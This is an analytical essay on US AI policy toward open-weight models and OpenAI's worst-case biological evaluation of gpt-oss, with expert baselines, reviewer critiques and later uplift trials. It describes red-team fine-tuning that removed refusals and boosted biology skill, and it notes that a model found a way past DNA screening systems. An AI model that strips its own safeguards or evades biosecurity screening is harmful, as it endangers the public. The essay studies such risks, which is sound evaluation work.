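The plan never uses the phrase "AI safety," as the law firm Steptoe (2025) noted, but it covers much of the subject. The White House warned that the most powerful AI systems might soon pose new risks in cyberattacks and CBRNE weapons. It put CAISI in charge of evaluating the systems for these risks, which settled some of the doubt about the center's future. Charlie Bullock (2025) listed this passage first in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, written for the Institute for Law and AI. He wanted the government to have the "personnel, expertise, and authorities" to guard against such risks.

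The weak point was CAISI's limited authority. It works with developers by agreement and, as Steptoe observed, has no power to issue regulations, so an American company could publish a frontier open-weight model without inviting CAISI to test it. The White House did not say whether CAISI should examine models before or after release. Testing after release is less useful for open models, because the developer of a closed model can still add a filter or restrict access, while a late test of an open model can only help other people prepare.

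Some open models might also fall outside the passage because they are not "frontier" systems. Hopkins was concerned about specialized biological models, trained on data such as DNA sequences. She wrote that chatbots mainly increase the number of people who could make a known weapon, while some biological models might help create a pathogen worse than any that exists. The largest biological model at the time was Evo 2, an open-weight model from February 2025, which took 2.25 × 10^24 operations to train. That is far less than the largest chatbots need but more than 20 times the level at which Biden's order had required developers of biological models to report. Hopkins wanted CAISI to work out which biological models deserved testing and to approach their developers itself.

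If CAISI tested an open model before release and found that it gave novices substantial help in making a pathogen, CAISI might ask the developer to wait, warn other agencies or publish its findings. The AI Action Plan recommends none of these steps. Its two passages on risk use identical words to call for building and updating evaluations, but neither sets a failing score or names an official who should act on one.

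The AI Action Plan often left enforcement details for later, as a strategy can, but elsewhere it set out consequences when the White House wanted them. States with burdensome AI rules might lose federal AI funding, and allies that undercut American export controls might face tariffs. For DNA screening, the White House asked for "enforcement mechanisms" and explicitly rejected reliance on voluntary promises.

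Two sentences in the plan come close to connecting open models with weapons risk. The White House wrote that regulators should, over time, "explore the use of evaluations" when they apply existing law to AI. Steptoe concluded that CAISI's findings might eventually lead to regulations, but the White House did not identify any existing law that would cover the publication of weights. In a passage on protecting American AI companies, the White House also wrote that government and industry must "balance the dissemination of cutting-edge AI technologies with national security concerns", which is the trade-off that open-weight models pose. But the only action it recommended there was to help companies guard against spies, hackers and disloyal employees. Those protections do not limit access to weights that a company has published.

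The White House's reason for evaluating American models also works poorly for open ones. The White House argued that American frontier models preview what foreign adversaries will soon have, because the United States leads in AI. Withers welcomed this idea, which resembles NTIA's "policymaking runway". But adversaries have an open model as soon as the developer publishes it, so testing it gives only as much warning as the time between the test and the release.

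### A deliberate choice or an omission

The administration may have deliberately chosen to leave models alone and stop attackers when they seek physical materials. The biosecurity passage is the best evidence for this. The White House wrote that AI could open new ways for malicious people to make pathogens, and that "the solution to this problem" was a layered system of screening. This screening takes place when someone orders DNA from a supplier, after a model has already given whatever help it can.

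Screening has an advantage over restricting models because it does not depend on which model the buyer used. The US government could not recall R1, but it could press suppliers to refuse suspicious orders. There are also far fewer suppliers to supervise than copies of a popular model. Hopkins considered it important that the new administration, like Biden's, recognized screening as a defense against AI-related risks. On this reading, CAISI evaluates models to forecast threats so that officials can strengthen other defenses, and it would not need the power to block a release.

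Screening DNA orders is a reasonable policy, and R1 made it more attractive, but it leaves a lot uncovered. It mainly affects one of the five stages of making a biological weapon, obtaining the agent, and does not help against chemical, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, which the White House had also listed among the risks. Steptoe asked how the rule would deal with suppliers outside the United States and whether it would cover the private work of institutions that receive federal money. An attacker with no federal funding could look for a supplier that does not screen. Hopkins added that a buyer can divide a dangerous order among several companies, which the proposed data sharing was meant to detect. Screening might make an attack much harder, but it does not justify ignoring what models can do.

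Other evidence suggests that the White House never considered the weapons risk of open models. It did not mention weapons in the plan's passage on open models, or open weights in the two passages on risk. If officials had considered the danger and decided to accept it, they could have made a good case that Chinese models were already public and that screening works regardless of the model. They used neither argument to defend open release. They also named the prevention of misuse in the plan's introduction as a principle for all three parts, which is hard to reconcile with a decision to ignore misuse when a company publishes a model.

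The repeated instruction on evaluations might also be a sign that officials assembled the plan from separate contributions, but this is weak evidence because they could have repeated it for emphasis. Hopkins welcomed its inclusion under both biosecurity and national security, and wanted CAISI to use it to focus on dangers that could cause a pandemic instead of running dozens of expensive tests for lesser harms.

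Little in the public discussion would have drawn the White House's attention to the gap. Steptoe described the open-model passage as a "significant win" for open source over security specialists who feared that such models would help America's rivals catch up. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, called the support for open models the "right call" in FedScoop's *Open-source AI could provide 'geostrategic value,' Trump AI plan says* (2025). The article mentioned critics' fears of misuse only briefly. CSET named immigration and solar and wind power as the plan's notable omissions. Bullock left the open-model passage out of his ten highlights.

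CSET credits the plan to Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Marco Rubio, in his role as national security adviser. They did not explain why they had treated open models and weapons risk separately. The emphasis on screening looks deliberate, because they called it the solution and asked for enforcement. The plan did not say what should happen if an open model failed an evaluation. This looks more like an oversight, since screening could not deal with most of the weapons that CAISI was supposed to test for. Either way, developers with a model ready to publish had to decide for themselves whether to release it. OpenAI faced that decision almost at once and published gpt-oss 13 days after the plan came out.

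## August 2025: OpenAI's worst-case biological test of gpt-oss

OpenAI published gpt-oss on August 5, 2025, after testing how dangerous an attacker could make it. Its researchers trained private copies of the model to comply with harmful requests and to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity, a process they called malicious fine-tuning (MFT). The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights. No federal rule required the test, and the researchers had little earlier work to draw on.

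### Two postponements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on March 31, 2025, that the company would publish an open-weight model with advanced reasoning abilities within the year. It would be the first since GPT-2 in 2019, according to ActuIA's *OpenAI delays launch of its open weight reasoning model again*. Altman postponed the launch in June, citing an unexpected technical breakthrough that needed more time. In July, about a week before the new date, he postponed it again without saying for how long.

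OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July for safety testing. Altman wrote that the company needed to "review high-risk areas" and that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back", according to BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*. Aidan Clark, who led research on the model, added that "this one can't be deprecated", as The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reports. OpenAI regularly retires its closed models, which it would not be able to do with gpt-oss.

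The delay hurt OpenAI commercially. In *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek*, Phillips took the delay as a sign that OpenAI was struggling to keep pace with Chinese open models, even though its closed models were months ahead. While OpenAI was still testing gpt-oss, two more Chinese models came out, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. They competed with gpt-oss but also made it easier to defend on safety grounds, because OpenAI could now compare gpt-oss with stronger models that anyone could already download.

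OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes, with about 117 billion and 21 billion weights, under a license that lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. The larger model runs on a single data-center chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes. On general tests the larger model came close to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed models at the time. OpenAI did the malicious fine-tuning only on the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, because it was more capable.

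### The two questions in the model card

Developers of earlier open models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, had estimated possible harm by reporting how often a model refused unsafe requests. OpenAI considered this useful but seriously flawed, because it measured the model as released and not as an attacker might change it.

OpenAI did test gpt-oss-120b as released, and found it below the High threshold in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity and in AI self-improvement. In the model card, OpenAI then asked two further questions:

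- Could an attacker fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach High capability in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity?
- Would releasing it significantly advance what open models can do in biology?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains its definition of High. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, the threat may be biological or chemical, and OpenAI compares the model's help with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. OpenAI tracks such abilities because they could lead to severe harm, which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It uses biology tests to judge both biological and chemical risk, so its conclusion about chemical weapons rests on them.

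Because the baseline is fixed at 2021, a dangerous model cannot fall below High just because other companies have released equally dangerous ones. On paper, that makes the threshold close to a measure of absolute risk. Marginal risk depends on whether a release advances what open models can do, which can change from one month to the next. OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight than in earlier releases, on the grounds that it could do little about an open model after publishing it.

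If gpt-oss had reached High, OpenAI's own rules would have made it difficult to release. The company had promised not to deploy a High model until safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk, and most of the safeguards it uses for closed models do not work when other people run the model on their own computers. OpenAI therefore had something close to a limiting principle, less than two weeks after the White House published a plan without one. But OpenAI could revise its framework at any time, and it kept some of the details private.

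### The assumed attacker

OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical skill, knowledge of machine learning and good infrastructure for training models. This attacker could collect specialized data and spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. Training the larger gpt-oss model had taken 2.1 million Nvidia H100 chip-hours.

Such an attacker is much more capable than the novice in the definition of High. Assembling some of the biology data the researchers used, for example, took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. The test is still relevant to novices if a skilled group alters the model and novices then use it. OpenAI also wanted an upper bound on what attackers could do with gpt-oss. If people with its own best training methods could not turn gpt-oss into a model that meaningfully helps novices, a less skilled attacker probably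 could not either. The bound applies only to attackers of roughly this kind, and a government or a rival AI company might do better.

The researchers relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and has its weights adjusted to make high-scoring behavior more likely. OpenAI had already used a great deal of reinforcement learning to build gpt-oss, so it expected further reinforcement learning to improve particular skills without making the model much more capable overall.

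### Two kinds of tuning

The researchers first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests by rewarding answers that complied. Refusals fell to nearly zero. The model still performed about as well as before on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, so an attacker could remove refusals without having to accept a less capable model. People had already published "uncensored" versions of other open models, so OpenAI could be fairly sure someone would do the same to gpt-oss.

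The researchers also trained the model to be better at biology by giving it specialized material and having it practice searching the web while it reasoned. Browsing had substantially improved earlier models' scores on the same kinds of test. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the researchers added data aimed at that skill. OpenAI described the training only in outline and did not release the altered models.

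Asking a finished model the same question many times and taking the most common answer is one inexpensive way to get more out of it. The researchers tried this on multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, and it did not improve the score. They concluded that using more computing power this way was unlikely to push the model to a higher level.

OpenAI had also tried to limit what gpt-oss learned about biology by filtering hazardous material, especially on biological weapons, out of the training text and separately cutting several biology-related datasets by about half. To test whether the halving mattered, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which did about equally well on general tests and had learned from the biology data without that cut. TheyTrained o4-mini not to refuse requests, as they had gpt-oss. The two models had similar biology scores, whereas o4-mini should have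 scored clearly higher if halving the data had weakened gpt-oss.

OpenAI concluded that reducing the data had not been an easy way to make the model safer. It added that an attacker might not gain much by training the model on more biology text either. The comparison is loose because the two models differed in other ways. It is also weak evidence against filtering in general, since a model can learn a subject well from half of the available text. AISI and its partners had removed dangerous material much more thoroughly in the experiment where filtering held up well against hostile fine-tuning.

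### The four biology tests

OpenAI used four main tests of its own, two of which concern protocols (written laboratory procedures). It compared each result with human experts' scores.

ProtocolQA consists of 108 questions adapted from a public set by FutureHouse, a research organization. Each question describes a commonly used protocol that contains a serious mistake, along with the result of following it, and the test-taker must explain how to fix the procedure. OpenAI made the questions harder by replacing multiple choice with short written answers. For comparison, nineteen scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience took the test. Their median score was 42%, but the researchers used a stricter baseline of 54%. OpenAI calls this figure the experts' consensus in the model card, and the score of an expert at the 80th percentile in the research paper.

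Gryphon Free Response requires long written answers on all five stages of making a biological weapon. OpenAI wrote the questions and marking instructions with Gryphon Scientific, a company with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work. A language model grades the answers. The expert baseline is about 20%. This is the only one of the four tests on which the released gpt-oss often refuses to answer, so it scores zero.

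The tacit knowledge test, also developed with Gryphon Scientific, is multiple choice. Some questions require contacting a paper's author or knowing people in the field, and others require experience with the procedure. The 80% baseline is the score obtained by taking the experts' most common answer to each question. This is a demanding standard because pooling answers cancels out many individual mistakes. An expert at the 80th percentile scored 63% alone.

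OpenAI created TroubleshootingBench for the gpt-oss release. Scientists wrote out protocols they had used themselves that weren't available online, then introduced mistakes in the physical steps, such as how to break up a tissue sample. After a quality check, OpenAI kept 52 protocols, with three questions on each. Twelve experts with doctorates answered one question per protocol. OpenAI used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as its baseline.

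OpenAI used unpublished protocols because a model that can browse the web may look up an answer instead of working it out. The researchers blocked certain websites during ProtocolQA for the same reason. OpenAI had reported that a version of o3 with browsing and without refusals scored 43% on that test, slightly better than the median expert. After OpenAI did more to keep the model from finding answers, the score fell below the expert median.

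### How the tuned model scored

OpenAI compared the tuned gpt-oss with o3 and three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528 (an updated version of R1), Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. It presented most of the scores in bar charts, which the website Paper Notes has transcribed into numbers. Those figures appear below alongside the expert baselines, all as percentages. The tuned gpt-oss and o3 could browse the web, unlike the Chinese models and the original gpt-oss.

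| Test | Expert baseline | Original gpt-oss | Tuned gpt-oss | o3, without refusals | Best Chinese open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 54 | 26.5 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 23.8 (R1-0528) |
| Gryphon Free Response | about 20 | 0 | 71.5 | 72.0 | 76.8 (Qwen 3 Thinking) |
| Tacit knowledge | 80 | 68.0 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 74.6 (Kimi K2) |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4 | 23.0 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 18.4 (R1-0528) |

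OpenAI's accounts of the tacit knowledge test differ. In the text of the paper, the tuned gpt-oss scores one point above o3 on this test and below o3 on the other three. In the model card and the transcribed chart, o3 ranks first on tacit knowledge too. The researchers used a nearly finished version of gpt-oss for the paper and the released version for the model card, which may explain the difference. A gap of about one point has little effect on the overall finding.

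The results varied widely by type of question. On Gryphon Free Response, every model that answered scored far above the experts, so the test is no longer much use for comparing leading models. On tacit knowledge, the tuned gpt-oss beat a strong individual expert but not the experts' pooled answers. The model did much worse on the two tests of finding mistakes in protocols, even though the researchers had added training for that skill. On ProtocolQA, it got just over half of OpenAI's baseline score and was well below the median expert.

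Most of the improvement came from the simplest changes, removing refusals and adding browsing, and OpenAI also attributed most of the gains to them. According to the Paper Notes figures, training gpt-oss to stop refusing raised its score on Gryphon Free Response from zero to 62.5%, and browsing and biology training together added another 9 points. On tacit knowledge, browsing raised the score by about 8 points, and the extra biology training added only 0.3.

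The scores alone don't show why the extra training added so little to gpt-oss. The model may already have been near the limit of what it could do, in which case a wealthy attacker would get a model not much more dangerous than an ordinary uncensored copy with a web browser. Or the researchers may not have had enough good biology data to teach it more, in which case an attacker with better data could make it more capable.

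In cybersecurity, the tuning brought little improvement, and the tuned model remained below both o3 and the High threshold.

### SecureBio's tests

OpenAI also worked with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies risks from biotechnology, on four further sets of questions:

| Test | What it covers | Format |
|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Knowledge needed to work with selected germs that infect people | Multiple choice |
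| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Common laboratory methods in molecular biology | 200 multiple-choice questions |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Solving problems in laboratory work with viruses | 101 multiple-choice questions that need no images |
| World-Class Biology | Expertise that only a small number of scientists have | 70 written answers |

To compare the tuned gpt-oss with a Chinese model that could also browse, the researchers used Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial search service that Perplexity had implied was built on R1. OpenAI reported that, on average, the tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than R1 with browsing.

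The transcribed charts fit that range on three of the four tests, with leads of 3.0 points on human pathogens, 4.5 on molecular biology and 4.8 on World-Class Biology. On virology, however, the charts show the tuned gpt-oss at 36.4% and R1 with browsing at 44.8%. If all four figures are right, the average lead was only about one point. More tuning also seems to have made gpt-oss worse at virology, although with 101 questions a difference of a few points could easily be due to chance.

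Besides using question sets, SecureBio gave the tuned model computer-based design tasks, and its staff tried to get dangerous help from it directly. According to OpenAI, SecureBio found the model generally better than the ordinary R1-0528 on this wider set of tasks, but below o3 "in overall reliability and depth". Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out after SecureBio finished, so OpenAI compared gpt-oss with them on its own tests.

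### Was gpt-oss an advance for open models?

OpenAI relied on those later comparisons to assess marginal risk. On TroubleshootingBench, both the original and the tuned gpt-oss did significantly better than all three Chinese models. On the other tests, at least one Chinese model came close to the tuned gpt-oss or beat it. No open model was consistently the best. OpenAI concluded that the release would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

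This comparison probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was. OpenAI had not fine-tuned the Chinese models for biology or given them the same browsing tools, and an attacker could do both. The researchers acknowledged that they were underestimating those models' worst-case capabilities. When they compared the Chinese models with the original gpt-oss, also without browsing, another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most tests.

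The lead on TroubleshootingBench is harder to dismiss because novices are thought to need the most help with hands-on laboratory problems, and because models were least likely to have seen the answers to this test. OpenAI treated it as one result among several. In the paper, OpenAI acknowledged that the release "may contribute a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities", but did not say how large an increase would have been too much. For the version it presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, OpenAI rewrote the end of the summary to say that the results had led it to believe the net new harm was limited.

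### The Safety Advisory Group's decision

The question of whether gpt-oss had reached High went to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of leaders from different parts of the company, not to the fine-tuning researchers. Under the framework, the group makes recommendations, OpenAI's management can accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Outside reviewers METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang had also commented on the method while OpenAI could still change it.

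The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, even after fine-tuning with OpenAI's best methods. OpenAI has not published the group's reasoning in detail. It described the decision as holistic, taking into account test results, likely attackers and available safeguards. OpenAI gave two specific reasons for thinking the model's abilities were limited. The model fell short at debugging complex protocols, and it could not interpret images, which matter in a lot of laboratory work.

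Protocol debugging mattered so much because the models had already passed most of the other tests. METR (2025) pointed out that o3 had beaten expert baselines on three of the four biology tests OpenAI used before it made TroubleshootingBench, all except ProtocolQA. One outside recommendation was to stop using ProtocolQA for decisions about High capability, because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI refused, saying that no other test gave the same information. Dropping ProtocolQA would also have removed one of the company's clearest pieces of evidence that its models were still below the threshold.

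OpenAI has not published a score at which a model counts as High. It told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore check that gpt-oss did worse than human experts on certain tests, but not whether it fell below OpenAI's thresholds.

### Why OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3

By August 2025, o3 was no longer OpenAI's most worrying model in biology, because the company had released ChatGPT Agent on July 17 and was treating it as High. But o3 was still a sensible comparison for gpt-oss, because OpenAI had already decided that o3 was below High. If the tuned gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, it should be below High as well. A comparison with ChatGPT Agent could not have shown that gpt-oss was below the threshold, since a model could be weaker than ChatGPT Agent and still be above it.

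For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. They treated its performance as a rough upper limit on what an attacker could get from the closed model by tricking it or by splitting a harmful task into parts that each looked harmless.

The argument depends on the judgment that o3 was safely below the threshold, but when OpenAI explained its decision on ChatGPT Agent, it described its models of that generation as "already on the cusp of High capability classification". OpenAI was cautious because a series of small improvements could add up to a dangerous one.

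SecureBio's findings support the view that ChatGPT Agent and o3 were close in capability. Its staff found ChatGPT Agent roughly as good as o3 on tasks that did not require finding and combining many sources, and better on tasks that did. ChatGPT Agent also did better than o3 on ProtocolQA, but scored below the median expert's 42%. OpenAI might therefore treat a model as High even if it was worse than experts at debugging protocols. The stronger evidence that gpt-oss was below High is that it trailed o3 on both debugging tests, by 11 points on ProtocolQA and about 6 on TroubleshootingBench.

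OpenAI could release ChatGPT Agent and, soon afterward, a version of GPT-5 with extra protections, so caution was easier with those models than it would have been with gpt-oss. In January, the U.S. AI Safety Institute had recommended that developers leave a margin of safety. The gap between gpt-oss and o3 provided some margin on laboratory debugging and almost none on tacit knowledge. OpenAI did not say how large a margin it thought it needed.

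### Limits that OpenAI acknowledged

The researchers listed several reasons why a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they had. Their training data was fairly small and did not cover every relevant skill. They gave the model simple tools, while other research had found that a system can do better when it splits a task among several AI agents or uses specialized software. They also did not try training the model on the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training text. OpenAI thought this might help more than reinforcement learning, because many harmful abilities depend on combining knowledge and not only on reasoning well.

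These limits are serious for a test meant to estimate the worst case. The researchers had advantages that few attackers could match, including OpenAI's training systems and data developed with biosecurity specialists. But they had to finish before the release, a deadline attackers don't have. The result is best understood as an estimate of what a well-funded group could have achieved in 2025.

The comparisons between models also had limits. Some scores had margins of error of several percentage points, so small differences may mean nothing. A model's rank also changed from test to test. The researchers compared models only by their scores, although an attacker might prefer one that is easier to fine-tune or that makes up fewer answers. They expected most differences in the testing setup to favor gpt-oss, so they were more confident in a result when another model beat it.

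Most of the questions tested harmless substitutes for the skills needed to make a biological weapon. Testing this way is safer and can show that a model lacks an important ability, but it is less informative about how much a person would gain from using the model. OpenAI defines High capability by what a novice could do with a model's help, but its published evaluation of gpt-oss did not include an experiment in which novices used the model in a laboratory. OpenAI inferred the likely effect on people from the model's answers.

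OpenAI judged the marginal risk of the release to be small but warned that developers should also consider absolute risk. It did not expect future open models to stay below High, and the researchers wrote that even small ones might reach that threshold if AI kept improving at a similar pace. They thought developers would then need new methods, such as ways to prevent users from training a model for certain tasks, and society would need better defenses against biological threats. They did not propose a rule for what a developer should do if a model reached High before those methods were ready.

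## August 2025 to 2026: what reviewers and later experiments say about the test

OpenAI's judgment that gpt-oss fell short of High capability has held up fairly well. In the largest laboratory trial on the subject, novices with access to stronger models than gpt-oss did not clearly outperform novices with only the internet. The test is less convincing as a worst-case estimate, because most of OpenAI's shortcuts led it to understate how capable a determined attacker might make gpt-oss. It also compared gpt-oss with the open models available in summer 2025, and that comparison soon became outdated.

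### What METR and SecureBio reviewed

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR reports that the approval process did not change its conclusions, but that it had to leave out one passage comparing the criteria for High capability in the published paper with those in an earlier draft. OpenAI considers its drafts confidential.

OpenAI wanted only suggestions that bore on catastrophic risk, would either draw more dangerous capability out of the model or improve the evaluations, and would take no more than 14 business days to carry out. METR did not consider whether OpenAI should publish the weights. OpenAI had first tried its method on o4-mini, and METR read a draft paper and transcripts from that trial run. OpenAI had the reviewers' comments before it ran the gpt-oss experiments, so the reviewers had a chance to change the test.

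METR made 17 recommendations and marked six of them as urgent. By its own count, OpenAI responded as follows.

| Kind of recommendation | Total | Implemented | Urgent | Urgent and implemented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing more capability out of the model | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| More evaluations and benchmarks | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ways to reduce the risk | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

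OpenAI counted nine recommendations as adopted, while METR's table lists eight. The extra one is probably the urgent request for clear High criteria, which METR considered only partly met.

Several of the recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether models can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. An earlier version had overestimated the models' ability, so OpenAI corrected it and retested them all. OpenAI also had o3 insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them. The tuned model still did poorly at debugging protocols, a result that is more believable because OpenAI had tried to improve the model's performance on that task.

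OpenAI explained in the model card why it turned down some of the reviewers' suggestions. It kept ProtocolQA, as described earlier. It did not rerun every test using the best of several attempts, because it expected little gain. It also declined to measure how well an attacker could do by using closed models for most questions and an open model for those the closed models refuse. OpenAI replied that closed models already answered nearly all of its harmless test questions, so the exercise would reveal little about real malicious tasks. That is a fair point about the measurement, but the danger remains untested, because an attacker could use both gpt-oss and a stronger closed model.

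METR also mentions, outside its assignment, that a biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss heavily for legitimate work and then publish the result, which anyone could misuse. OpenAI's test assumed an attacker with a budget in the millions of dollars, so it does not cover a well-meaning company that spends much more.

SecureBio tested the tuned gpt-oss model, mainly against R1-0528, the strongest open model at the time. OpenAI acknowledged that the browsing setup for R1 introduced some uncertainty. After Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, OpenAI, rather than SecureBio, compared them with the tuned gpt-oss and judged both competitive. OpenAI's claim that the release added little risk depended heavily on that comparison.

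### Rival models without the same tuning

OpenAI did not tune the Chinese models for biology, which biases its estimate of marginal risk upward. OpenAI replied that it did not have the capacity to tune every model it used for comparison. The bias favors caution in deciding whether to release gpt-oss. It does not affect whether gpt-oss reached High, because OpenAI judged that against o3 and human experts.

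The omission matters more for later releases. The test did not measure how dangerous Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 Thinking would have been after fine-tuning. A developer who defends a new model as no more dangerous than what people can already download needs to know how dangerous the existing models can become when fine-tuned.

### Test questions and laboratory work

Most of OpenAI's questions used harmless substitutes for dangerous work, and it is harder to tell which way this biased the results. A good score can overstate the danger, because a novice still has to ask the right question, notice a wrong answer and do the work by hand. Scores can also understate the danger if the questions miss an important skill. Later experiments mostly suggest that test scores overstated the danger for novices using the models of 2025.

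Zhang and colleagues found that novices did far better on written and computer tasks with AI, but that the models often scored higher alone than the novices did using them. The novices were not getting all the help the models could provide. OpenAI tested gpt-oss alone, so its scores are probably closer to an upper limit on what a novice using the model would achieve.

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is more directly relevant because its AI group could use o3, which outscored the tuned gpt-oss on most of OpenAI's biology tests. The group could also use Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and, for about the last two weeks, GPT-5. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers gave them goals but no procedures, and they had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

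AI did not help more people finish the core sequence, but it seems to have helped with growing cells. In that task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but were much worse at helping people assemble DNA, often producing incorrect sequences and recommending the wrong materials. Participants with AI made their first requests for materials earlier, but were about as likely as the others to request the right ones.

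OpenAI thought gpt-oss was limited partly because it could not interpret images. In the trial, about 60% of the AI group uploaded images to their models, but participants who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. The missing ability may therefore have mattered less than OpenAI thought, though this evidence is weak because participants chose how to use the models.

The trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Outside experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Smaller laboratory trials add little evidence. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language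 Models* (2026) lists an eight-person trial by Anthropic, which found no evidence of uplift, and a pilot with five people in each group, in which the results tended to favor the AI users.

Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as an estimate of worst-case risk. They expect both the models and people's skill at using them to improve. But their participants did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials from outside, or join the separate tasks into one continuous project, all of which a real attacker would have to do. Success in the trial therefore would not have meant that a participant could make a weapon.

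It is also unclear how much uplift would be alarming, because OpenAI defines High by "meaningful" help and gives no number. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* is one of the few attempts to link uplift to the risk of an outbreak. Forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold gain from AI, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Hong and colleagues estimated a gain well below fivefold for a typical task. The forecasts are only opinions, but they suggest that mid-2025 models were not yet giving novices a dramatic advantage.

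None of this is very reassuring about people who already have laboratory skills. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that experts in neighboring subjects could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. It also cites work in which leading models accurately guided a user through recovering a live virus from purchased DNA. OpenAI defined its biology threshold around novices, so a model could fall below it and still be useful to a trained virologist.

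### Simple tools

OpenAI gave its biology model a web browser and little else. An attacker could use better tools, so this choice biases the estimate downward.

OpenAI's defense is that more elaborate methods achieved little in its own experiments. In cybersecurity, it tried training the model on successful solutions and having it choose among several possible next steps, but no such method added more than four percentage points. In biology, taking the most common of many answers did not help either. These results make it unlikely that an attacker could get much better answers just by asking again. They don't show what gpt-oss could do with good biological software, which OpenAI did not test.

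Later work strengthens this objection. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems designed for biology make far fewer mistakes when analyzing DNA sequences, and such mistakes were a large part of what held their AI group back. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, experts can use agents to try many more designs than before, and agents can also help people strip the safeguards from specialized biological models. This bias grows with time because people can keep attaching better tools to the same gpt-oss weights.

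SecureBio now tests agents as well as knowledge. According to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, one version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed OpenAI model, did better than any earlier model on a task about DNA screening. It found a way past certain screening systems, although SecureBio thought a malicious person would find the method inconvenient in practice. GPT-5.6 Sol is much more capable than gpt-oss, so the result does not mean that gpt-oss could have done the same with better tools. But it suggests that a test based mostly on questions will miss more as models improve. Agents may also learn to get around the screening that the White House relied on.

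### Knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out

OpenAI removed hazardous biological material from the training text for gpt-oss and did not add it back when it tried to make the model dangerous, though an attacker might. This also biases the estimate downward, by an amount that depends on how hard it is to teach the model the removed material.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the experiment by AISI, EleutherAI and Oxford mentioned earlier, studied this. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained the baseline model on all of the text. For the others, they used a list of terms to flag documents that might concern dangerous biology. Their strong filter deleted every document with two or more of those terms, about 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training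 and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A weaker version used a second AI model to check the flagged documents in the final phase and keep the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training, and the filtered models did about as well as the baseline on unrelated subjects.

The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subjects. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, while safeguards that developers add after training typically fail within a few hundred. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly disabled one of the best of these added safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

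OpenAI's conclusion that filtering "did not lead to easy wins" is too broad for its experiment. Its comparison of gpt-oss with o4-mini seemed to contradict the results of O'Brien and colleagues, but it measured the effect of halving several biology datasets, not the effect of the filter for hazardous material. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly everything on particular subjects. They also tested mainly what small models could remember, whereas gpt-oss is much larger and can reason its way to some answers.

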